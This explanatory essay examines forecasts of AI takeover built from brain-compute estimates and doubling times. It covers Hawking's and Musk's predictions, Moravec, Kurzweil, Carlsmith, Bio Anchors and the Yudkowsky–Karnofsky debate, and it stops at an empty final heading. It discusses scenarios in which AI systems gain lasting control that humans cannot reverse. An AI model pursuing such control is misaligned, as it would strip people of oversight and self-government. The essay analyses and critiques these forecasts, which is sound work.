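# Predicting AI Takeover from Compute Thresholds and Doubling Times

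## What is the argument from a compute threshold to machine control?

Some forecasters use the growth of computing to predict when AI will take over. They estimate how much computing a human brain does, choose a multiple of that amount as the point at which machines would outmatch people, and calculate when the world's machines will reach it. "Takeover", or "machine control", means that AI systems gain lasting control over decisive resources and institutions and that humans cannot reverse it. "Compute" means the computing work, or the hardware, that people use to train and run AI systems. A compute threshold is the amount of compute at which a forecaster expects some outcome.

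The public often hears these predictions in a sentence or two, without the arithmetic. Two predictions made a quarter of a century apart show what the argument involves.

### Hawking in 2001, Musk in 2026

In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* published an interview in which it asked the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking whether robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race was the more likely successor to mankind. Hawking said that genetic engineering would improve people slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, whereas "computers double their speed and memories every 18 months". He added, "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." The quotations come from *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (Angelica, 2001), a notice on KurzweilAI.net, whose staff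 asked Hawking for his original comments after learning that the press had garbled them.

Hawking's remarks were garbled somewhere in translation from English to German and back. Associated Press' *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001) and Carrell's *Hawking* (2001), in The Independent, both led with genetic engineering as the way for people to compete with AI, although Hawking had called a direct connection between brain and computer urgent. IT World Canada came closer to his text, keeping both the 18-month doubling time and the 18 years he allowed for a genetic change to show its effects. The most important error here is in Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001), in The Observer, which had Hawking say that computers double their performance "every month". At that rate, twelve doublings, a 4,096-fold increase, take one year. At Hawking's actual rate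 they take 18 years, the same time he allowed for the genetic change.

In July 2026, Elon Musk told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years, or about 2031. "Roughly five years is my guess", he said in the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer he founded as xAI. Minton Beddoes then asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years' time, and he replied, "I think it is unlikely." That reply is ambiguous on its own, but he next remarked that one can hardly imagine chimpanzees in charge of something vastly more intelligent, which makes clear he meant that humans are unlikely to remain in charge. The Indian Express understood him the same way. Musk hedged both predictions, but the video's title presented the second as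 certain, stating that humans "will no longer be in control in ten years".

Musk had been giving similar figures all year. At Davos in January, according to Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026), he said that AI could be smarter than any individual human within the year and smarter than all of humanity combined within five. On a podcast the same month, Fortune reported, he gave 2030 as the date for AI surpassing humanity combined. In February he told Patel, in *Elon Musk*, a long podcast interview, that it would take "maybe" five or six years. An earlier forecast is the one that mentions compute explicitly. In a conversation with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Fortune (2024) covered that April, Musk expected AI to be smarter than every human on earth within five years, or by about 2029. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human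 Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* quoted the quantity he had in mind as the "total amount of sentient compute", which nobody has a way to measure.

Neither man published a calculation. Hawking gave a doubling time but no threshold or date, while Musk gave a threshold and two dates but no growth rate to connect them to the present. Musk came closest in a June 2026 post, quoted in Business Today (2026), where he wrote that using one millionth of the Sun's power for AI would yield "much more than a million times the intelligence of all of humanity". Converting power into a multiple of human intelligence requires figures for computing per watt and computing per person, and he gave neither in the post.

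Musk also sells the technology he is making forecasts about. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarked that his decision to look on the bright side of AI "conveniently serves his own interests". This doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it is a reason to want to see how he reached it.

### Work, speed and doubling

Anyone who tries to supply that working has to distinguish two similar units, FLOP for an amount of work and FLOP/s for speed. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) does 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast takes 1,000 days to do the same work. Writers often use "FLOPS" for either unit, so the reader has to work out which they mean.

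The two units apply to different stages of an AI system. Developers first train a model, using software that adjusts the model's internal numbers over weeks or months until its output on a huge body of examples is good enough. The natural measure of this stage is the total computation used, called training compute, in FLOP. People then run the model, which is called inference. Computing speed matters at this stage because it limits how many copies can work at once and how fast each one goes. Musk expects most AI computing to be inference.

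Human-equivalent compute is an estimate, in FLOP/s, of the computing speed needed to match one human brain. It can be compared directly with the speed of the hardware that runs models, but it must be multiplied by a length of time before it can be compared with a training total. Claims about all of humanity should use installed compute, the combined speed of all the AI hardware in existence at a given time. Dividing installed compute by the human-equivalent figure gives the number of human brains that the hardware matches in compute, which can be compared with the world's eight billion people.

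People in the industry often count hardware in watts instead. In February 2026, Patel put the world's stock at "maybe 20-25 gigawatts of compute". In the same conversation, Musk wondered how many petawatts of intelligence would be silicon and how many biological. Watts are a convenient unit because data centres run short of power, but converting them to FLOP/s depends on the chips' efficiency, which changes with each generation.

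Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double. Under exponential growth it stays constant, and after t years a quantity with doubling time T is 2^(t/T) times its starting value. Hawking's doubling time of 18 months means growth of about 1.6 times in one year, ten times in five years and a hundred times in ten. Forecasters call a factor of ten, or about 3.32 doublings, an order of magnitude. Many of them also count better software as if it were more hardware. If a new method needs half the FLOP for the same result, they say that effective compute has doubled, even if the hardware is unchanged.

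### Three events that forecasters run together

Human-level AI, the singularity and takeover are different things, and a date for one isn't a date for the others.

An AI is human-level if it can do the intellectual work that a person can do. It might still do that work inside a company that owns it, under laws that people enforce, and on machines that people can switch off.

*Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the singularity as a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and drives change so rapid that humans can no longer predict or control it. This definition concerns control over the course of technology, which people could lose while still controlling governments, armies and power stations. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the term, expects human-level AI in 2029 but the singularity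 only in 2045. Musk uses the term for a period of years that has already begun, with the loss of control coming later. He told Patel in February that people would find themselves in the singularity and think they still had "a long way to go". He later posted "We are in the Singularity", two days after recording the interview in which he gave humans up to ten years in control.

Takeover refers to who holds power, so the result could be good or bad for people. Musk, for example, expects people to lose control but doesn't expect a catastrophe. He calls "amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, while granting that the risk from AI and robots is "not zero". He hopes that AI with the right values would want to keep humanity going, since he doesn't expect people to be able to force it to.

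### The five steps

To get from hardware to takeover, a forecaster needs all of the following.

1. One human brain does work that some number of FLOP/s can match.
2. At some multiple of that number (one brain, all living brains, a million times all of them) something decisive happens.
3. Compute grows at a known rate and will go on growing at that rate until it reaches the multiple.
4. What AI systems can do rises along with the compute behind them, so that hardware equal to so many brains brings the abilities of so many brains.
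5. Once AI systems have those abilities, control passes to them.

The human figure, the multiple and the growth rate together give the date when a certain quantity of hardware will exist. Treating that as the date when control of the world changes hands requires two more assumptions: that compute leads to capability, and that capability leads to control. An error in the human figure or the growth rate makes the date too early or too late. If capability doesn't lead to control, the hardware could arrive on the predicted day without a takeover following.

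Measurement helps most with the growth rate. Analysts can count the chips that manufacturers sell, look up their speeds and calculate how fast total computing power has risen. But this record covers only the past, and the claim that the same pace will hold for another five or twenty years is an assumption. Hawking makes a similar assumption without stating it when he infers a future danger from the claim that computers double their performance every 18 months.

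No instrument can measure a living brain's FLOP/s directly, so the figure for the brain combines measurement with modelling. Biologists can count nerve cells and record how often they fire, but the modeller decides how many arithmetic operations each firing represents.

The forecaster chooses the multiple rather than measuring it, and Musk alone has used several. "Smarter than any individual human" describes how good a single system is, while "the sum of human intelligence" describes a total. With Patel he spoke of a time when humans would hold less than 1% of all intelligence, a ratio of about a hundred to one against them, and then of "a million times more silicon intelligence". He tied the loss of control to these last two, not to parity. The choice makes a large difference, because going from one brain to eight billion takes about 33 doublings, and reaching a million times humanity takes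 another 20. It may also explain why his date for the end of human control falls five years after his date for parity. At Hawking's rate of doubling, machines would reach ten times the human total five years after parity and a hundred times after ten years.

The claim that more compute brings more capability rests on evidence up to the present and on an assumption beyond it. Testers can score models on problems and compare the scores with the compute that went into each model. That evidence does not cover hardware equal to all human brains, or anything one could call a sum of intelligence. Kurzweil saw early on that the link between compute and capability needed its own argument. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, published within days of the *Focus* interview, Kurzweil (2001) judged Hawking's view of the acceleration "essentially on target" but added that growth in computation was not its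 only cause. He said scientists were also learning to reverse-engineer the brain, which would supply the software. Hawking's statement gives no reason why faster machines should become intelligent.

Some later forecasters avoid having to estimate the brain's FLOP/s by extrapolating from the doubling time of a direct measure of capability instead of hardware. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. These forecasts still have to identify a capability level that matters, assume the trend will last until models reach it, and explain why reaching it would lead to machine control.

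There are no measurements for that last link, because no society has yet contained machines beyond such a threshold, so forecasters rely on argument and analogy. In 2001 Hawking went from the threshold to machine control with only an "and". Musk argues from proportion that a party with 1% of the intelligence will not be in charge of the other 99%, and that at a million to one it would be "foolish to assume" that people had any way to keep control. By August 2026 he had apparently gone further. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026), a hostile piece that relied on reporting by The Information, reported that he told staff at the software company Cursor that uncontrollable AI was inevitable, this time without giving a date.

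Hawking, by contrast, dropped the 18-month doubling time and the direct step from intelligence to takeover. According to *Stephen Hawking on A.I*, a page of his remarks, he told a London conference in 2015 that he expected computers to overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years", and that people would then need to make sure the computers had goals aligned with their own. On this view, what happens after computers overtake humans depends on the computers' goals, which can't be determined from a count of FLOP/s.

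## How much computing matches one human brain, or all of them?

The argument depends on an estimate of how much computing matches one human brain. Most published estimates fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. The top of that range is ten thousand times the bottom, or about 13 doublings, and much of the gap comes from differences in what the estimators chose to count.

### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

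The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it better than most of the brain, and robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. A robot-vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

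1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gave him 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. An instruction isn't always a FLOP, since fetching a number from memory counts as one too, but at this level of precision people treat the two as interchangeable.

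The 100 instructions came from working software, so the figure for the retina has some practical basis. Scaling it up to the brain is less certain, because that assumes a cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. Moravec also gave neuron counts, about 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. By neuron count the brain is only 1,000 times as large, so the same method gives 10^12, a hundred times less, and nothing about the retina shows which ratio is right.

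Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose machine. That is about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed 30 million MIPS, an efficiency of about a third would have sounded plausible too.

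Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000. Moravec conceded that this probably isn't enough to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the same job as a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each cell.

Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or roughly 10^16. According to the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021) in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach this figure in 2023 and ten billion times as much in 2049. The 2049 level, 10^26, is Kurzweil's figure for all of humanity, or roughly ten billion brains at 10^16 each. He places the singularity at a billion times that level. At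 Moravec's 10^14 per brain, today's eight billion people come to only 8 × 10^23.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, wanted a more careful estimate to help it judge when advanced AI might arrive. Its researcher Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the computing power needed in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

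The mechanistic method builds its estimate up from individual cells. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. A modeller can represent each such effect with a single number and add the numbers up, which takes very little arithmetic. A modeller who thinks more of the biology matters can also include the way synapses strengthen and weaken with use, the chemicals that drift between cells, or the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons. Each addition raises the FLOP/s required. Carlsmith found estimates from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible on this method, and he thought the reasons for going lower were stronger than those for going higher.

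The functional method generalizes Moravec's approach. It takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, and scales up the computing they need for that job to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure what the visual cortex, the other usual candidate, is doing. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest figures above the mechanistic range, though he treated them as very weak evidence.

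Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the computing needed to match a brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Carlsmith didn't consider this method airtight, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed the limit. His fourth method, which he discussed only briefly, uses the communication between parts of the brain.

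Taking everything together, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and he gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. The range often quoted as his answer, 10^13 to 10^17, comes from the mechanistic method alone. Even 10^14 may be enough, because the most efficient way to do what a brain does need not resemble the brain's way. Carlsmith warned that his central figure is not the FLOP/s "uniquely 'equivalent' to the brain". He also assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, and the right software, which may be very hard to create.

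Hardware in this range already existed when Carlsmith published. Nvidia's V100, a $10,000 graphics chip, ran at about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10^17. If Carlsmith's best guess was right, Fugaku had the arithmetic speed of several hundred brains, but nobody knew how to make it do what one brain does. Matching the computing speed of a single brain therefore can't be decisive, at least not without the software.

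These estimates rest on a limited understanding of how brains work. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better recordings may not be enough. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, where they could observe and manipulate everything. They found interesting structure in the data but couldn't work out from it how the chip processed information.

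Because there is so little evidence, experts rely on their starting assumptions. Some start with simple models that have had some success and want proof that the brain needs more. Others start with the full complexity of the cell and won't accept a simplification until someone shows that it leaves nothing out. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, cautioned that the experts he consulted may have leaned towards low figures.

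### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Arithmetic may be the wrong thing to count. Large computers often spend more effort moving information between their parts than calculating with it, and the brain spends a good deal of its energy sending spikes down fibres. In AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, the researchers therefore estimated communication. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second. To measure it, engineers have a computer search a huge random network of points and links, and count how many links it follows each second. In a brain the neurons are the points and the synapses are the links, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link. The calculation is short:

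(1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The best computer in the November 2014 rankings, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13, so it either matched a brain or fell short by a factor of about thirty. At the time, brain-level communication would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts expected the price to fall tenfold about every four years and drop below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

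This method needs fewer guesses about what a neuron computes, but it leaves out communication inside neurons and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one step in the benchmark. The benchmark's networks also have about 32 links per point, while a neuron has several thousand, though AI Impacts expected that difference to matter little.

The same count largely explains why the arithmetic estimates differ. The low end of the count gives about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s if each spike that crosses a synapse takes one FLOP, and the high end gives about 6 × 10^16 if each takes a hundred. Those two figures span nearly all of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Kurzweil's estimate sits near the top because he allowed 200 calculations a second at every connection. Yudkowsky notes that this is about as fast as a typical neuron can fire. At any given moment, most neurons fire far more slowly. With an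 average of one spike a second, Kurzweil's connections would give 10^14, the same as Moravec's figure.

### How much computing it takes to train such a system

All these figures are for running a system that already works, and training one takes far more computation than using it once. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. The brain's speed is therefore only one input to an estimate of the compute needed to train a human-level system.

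Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, took up that question in a 2020 draft report known as Bio Anchors. She wanted to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using six comparisons with biology and weighting each by how likely she thought it was to be right. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, has summarized the six comparisons.

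- **A human lifetime (5%).** Training takes as much computation as a brain does between birth and the age of 32. At 10^15 FLOP/s, 32 years (about a billion seconds) comes to 10^24 FLOP.
- **A neural network the size of a brain, trained over short (20%), medium (30%) or long (15%) horizons.** The horizon is how much experience the system needs before it can tell whether a small change to it helped or hurt.
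- **The genome (10%).** The system has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and each adjustment takes a long stretch of experience to test. The median is about 10^33 FLOP.
- **Evolution (10%).** Training takes as much computation as all animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP.

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six are too low.

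The compute needed for training depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose, for illustration, that a network runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^13 trials to learn. If each trial takes one second of experience, training takes 10^28 FLOP. If each takes a year, training takes about 3 × 10^35 FLOP, thirty million times as much, even though the figure for the brain is the same. Predicting the next word in a text gives feedback almost at once, while running a company may not give any for months. In 2020 nobody knew which kind of training a transformative system would need.

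The lifetime comparison got a low weight because OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train. That was already a tenth of a human lifetime on these figures, yet GPT-3 was nowhere near a tenth of the way to an adult's abilities in any obvious sense. At the other end, Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed criticisms of the evolution anchor in 2023. The anchor counts only the computation inside the animals. Engineers who wanted to repeat evolution in a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment, which could take far more computing. The anchor may therefore be too low to serve as an upper limit, although people often treat it as one on the grounds that human engineers should do at least as well as blind evolution.

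To turn the FLOP requirement into a date, Cotra projected how quickly better algorithms would reduce it, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much more developers would be willing to spend. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) reports her result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. When Cotra released the draft, she warned that her specific numbers were "very much in flux".

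In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI about ten years earlier, to around 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons, none of which was a discovery about the brain, were that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, that training over short horizons looked more promising, and that AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

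In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) traces the largest error in the 2020 forecast to its estimate of how fast algorithms improve, which also had nothing to do with the brain. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30% a year. Alexander cites later Epoch AI data, taken from a 2025 review by John Crox, that put the gain at about 200% a year. At that rate the compute requirement halves in under eight months, compared with more than two and a half years at Cotra's rate. Crox used Epoch AI's numbers in a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got a forecast of 2030. Alexander adds that the choice of biological comparison hardly affected the date, because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized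 network with a horizon of hours to days would have given almost the same answer.

### Does the brain figure fix anything?

In a 2021 essay written as an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, Yudkowsky argued that the whole exercise was a mistake. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computing evolution needed, but evolution's methods were very unlike those of engineers, so forecasters can't infer from it how much engineers will need in any particular year.

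He illustrated this with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and chips use power in different ways. He argued that brains and AI systems also use computation in different ways, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know so little about how either one uses it.

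Yudkowsky was confident that a sufficiently skilled builder could eventually make a human-level mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. His reason was that neurons are slow, and the brain makes up for it by running billions of them at once. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors can't always divide up a job whose steps have to happen in order. He also said that the first working design might need much more computing.

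Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that the anchors were meant to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. He argued that once developers could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody would probably build transformative AI that way or find a cheaper way first. A new method would make the date earlier, but the calculation would still be useful as a soft upper limit. On the 20 watts, Karnofsky replied that he would take power seriously if it had the same record as computation. For example, AI performance would have to rise steadily with the power used, and insect-like abilities would have to appear at about an insect's level of power. He thought computation came close to meeting that standard.

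A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that this assumes what Yudkowsky denies. If evolution and human research search for intelligence along unrelated paths, we can infer little about the compute one needs from the compute the other needs. Karnofsky replied that even when two methods are very different, the compute one needs can be a reasonable guess at the most the other will need. That reply is fair as long as brute force works at all, and the two men made different predictions about that. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off not far above GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to it, with decades of further improvements, would be a strong contender.

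So far, the evidence favors Karnofsky in that disagreement. According to Alexander, no change of paradigm had come by 2026, and performance had mostly kept rising predictably with compute. Developers have changed their methods, notably by letting models compute for longer before they answer, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact claim about an unchanged GPT. Yudkowsky was closer on the date. He expected AI well before the 2050s, and in his essay he mocked the assumed rate of algorithmic progress as an adjustable number that could produce whatever date people found comfortable. The forecast was off because that rate was wrong, but the error came from faster progress within the existing approach, not from the new approach he had in mind.

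### The estimates side by side

The first six rows of the table give speeds, and the last three give training totals.

| Author | Year | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, as quoted by Yudkowsky | 1988 | Retina, scaled up to the brain | 10^13 operations/s |
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 instructions/s |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | Connections × 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 operations/s; about 10^26 for humanity |
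| AI Impacts | 2014 data | Synapses × average firing rate | 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Modelling the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Judgement over all four methods | 10^15 FLOP/s probably enough |
| Cotra | 2020 | One human lifetime | about 10^24 FLOP |
| Cotra | 2020 | Genome | about 10^33 FLOP |
| Cotra | 2020 | All of evolution | about 10^41 FLOP |

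More neuroscience could narrow the mechanistic estimates. Uncertainty about the average firing rate alone accounts for a factor of twenty in the TEPS figure, and better recordings would reduce that. Experiments could also show whether the slow chemistry inside neurons and the brain's other cells contribute to thinking or mainly keep the tissue alive, which affects how many FLOP to count per spike. A simulated worm that behaved like a real one would help most, because researchers could then simplify it step by step to see how much detail it needs to keep behaving like a worm.

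Moravec wanted to know how much computing an efficient program would need to do a brain's work by different methods. That amount depends on engineering, and people will learn it by building such programs. The same is true of the computing needed to train them. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about neurons and still disagree about what those facts imply for AI.

Even an exact figure for one brain would not settle how to add brains together. Eight billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, but they don't form one mind, and they coordinate mostly by talking and writing. Hardware that fast might run one enormous system or eight billion copies of a much smaller one, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same abilities.

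## How do a threshold and a doubling time produce a date?

A forecaster who sets the threshold at humanity's 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s (10^15 for each of eight billion brains) also needs to know how much compute exists now and how long it takes to double in order to calculate a date.

### The formula

To find the wait t, the forecaster sets the growth factor, 2^(t/T) for a doubling time T, equal to the threshold divided by the present level. Solving for t gives

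wait = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ present level).

The log2 of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log2(8) is 3. The forecaster counts the remaining doublings and multiplies by the time each one takes.

The following example assumes, in round numbers, that installed compute is 10^22 FLOP/s and doubles every 7 months, and that the threshold is the 8 × 10^24 above.

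8 × 10^24 ÷ 10^22 = 800

log2(800) ≈ 9.6 doublings

9.6 × 7 months ≈ 67 months, or 5.6 years

These inputs are close to real ones. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in AI work, so the total is roughly 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The 7-month doubling time matches Epoch AI's estimate that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, though that pace may not last.

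Counting from the start of 2026, machines would match humanity's compute in the second half of 2031, which is also when Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence. The agreement is weak evidence for either date, because very different inputs give nearly the same answer. Assuming 10^14 FLOP/s per brain and a doubling every 11 months gives a wait of 5.8 years, while 10^17 and a doubling every 4 months gives 5.4 years. Someone who hears only the date can't tell which inputs the forecaster believes, or whether the forecaster calculated it.

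### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one stipulation and keeps the others.

| Change | Threshold ÷ present level | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 9.6 | 5.6 years |
| 10^13 FLOP/s per brain | 8 | 3 | 21 months |
| 10^17 FLOP/s per brain | 80,000 | 16.3 | 9.5 years |
| Doubling every 24 months | 800 | 9.6 | 19 years |
| 1,000 times humanity | 800,000 | 19.6 | 11.4 years |
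| A billion times humanity | 8 × 10^11 | 39.5 | 23 years |

The date depends on the logarithms of the figure for one brain, the number of people, the multiple and the present level of compute. A tenfold error in any of these four inputs therefore moves the date by 3.32 doublings, or 23 months at this pace, however far off the threshold is. Setting the threshold at 1,000 times humanity's compute instead of at parity adds 5.8 years, and setting it at a billion times adds 17.

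This makes the date surprisingly insensitive to uncertainty about the brain. AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities, which ranged from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS. At the top of that range, the wait in the example is 31 years. At the bottom, the ratio is 0.8 and its logarithm is negative, so the machines passed humanity about two months ago. A difference of sixteen orders of magnitude therefore moves the date by only about 31 years. If the brain requires a thousand times more computing power than assumed, the date is less than six years later.

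Raising the threshold adds little delay only if the doubling time is short. The doubling time multiplies the whole logarithm, so an error in it shifts the date by more the further away the threshold is. Adding a single month to the doubling time delays parity by almost ten months and delays a billion times humanity by more than three years. A doubling every 24 months is the pace that Gordon Moore, later chairman of Intel, noted in the 1970s for the number of transistors on a chip. At that pace, parity takes 19 years and a billion times humanity takes 79. The estimate of the brain's compute also matters more when growth is slow. Its range of 10^13 to 10^17 spreads the date over less than eight years when compute doubles every 7 months, and over almost 27 when it doubles every 24.

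If both inputs are uncertain, their errors combine. The smaller brain estimate with fast growth gives 21 months, while the larger estimate with slow growth gives nearly 33 years.

The doubling time needn't be wrong by much, or wrong from the start. Epoch AI's newer figure, in its *Data Insights* for October 2026, is a doubling every nine months for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. If installed compute settled into that pace, the wait in the example would rise from 5.6 years to 7.2. When growth changes partway, the forecaster has to add up the stages separately. Suppose compute doubles every 7 months for three years and then every 24 months. The first stage covers 5.1 doublings, the remaining 4.5 take nine years, and the total is twelve years, more than twice the original answer. Someone checking the forecast during those first three years would have found it exactly on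 track. (The doubling time could also shrink, for instance if AI sped up its own development, and then the date would come sooner.)

### Kurzweil's route to 2045

Kurzweil's date for the singularity is probably the best-known result of this method, and unlike Hawking and Musk, he published his inputs. He gave them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* in calculations per second, which one can treat as FLOP/s at this level of precision. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument.

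1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world was already spending more than $10^11 a year on computation in 2005, and by 2030 it will spend $10^12.
3. That sum buys a billion lots of $1,000, so a year's new hardware will do at least 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also do about 10^26. In the early 2030s, then, manufacturers will add one humanity's worth of computing every year.
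5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second by itself. The same yearly spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times humanity.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step, in 2045.

The formula also works backwards, giving the doubling time a forecaster must be assuming from two levels and the time between them. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the compute that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10^17 to 10^26, a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Each doubling takes 5.6 months if the period runs from 2031 to 2045, six months if it starts in 2030, and just under five if it starts in 2033.

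That is about twice as fast as the pace Kurzweil usually quoted. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling "about every year", which he said meant a factor of a billion in thirty years. Thirty years from the early 2030s is the early 2060s.

He could answer that the pace itself was speeding up. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, had plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. The appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, fits a curve to data of this kind:

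calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

On this curve the doubling time falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2049. A $1,000 computer matches one human brain in 2023 and ten billion in 2049. That takes 33 doublings, one every nine and a half months on average, which is faster than yearly but much slower than in the main argument. The appendix therefore reaches 10^26 about four years after 2045. In 2045, the curve gives roughly 2.4 × 10^24 per $1,000, so a trillion dollars of hardware would have about 24 million times the computing capacity of all human brains.

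Kurzweil's starting point also varies. In the question-and-answer piece, he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of about a thousand human brains by 2030. That is 10^19 calculations per second, a hundred times the figure in step 1. From there, computing power would have to double every 7.7 months to reach 10^26 in 2045.

None of these discrepancies moves his date by much, so the six-month doubling time is the assumption that needs defending. At that rate, a hundredfold disagreement moves the date by a little over three years.

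### Why a billion?

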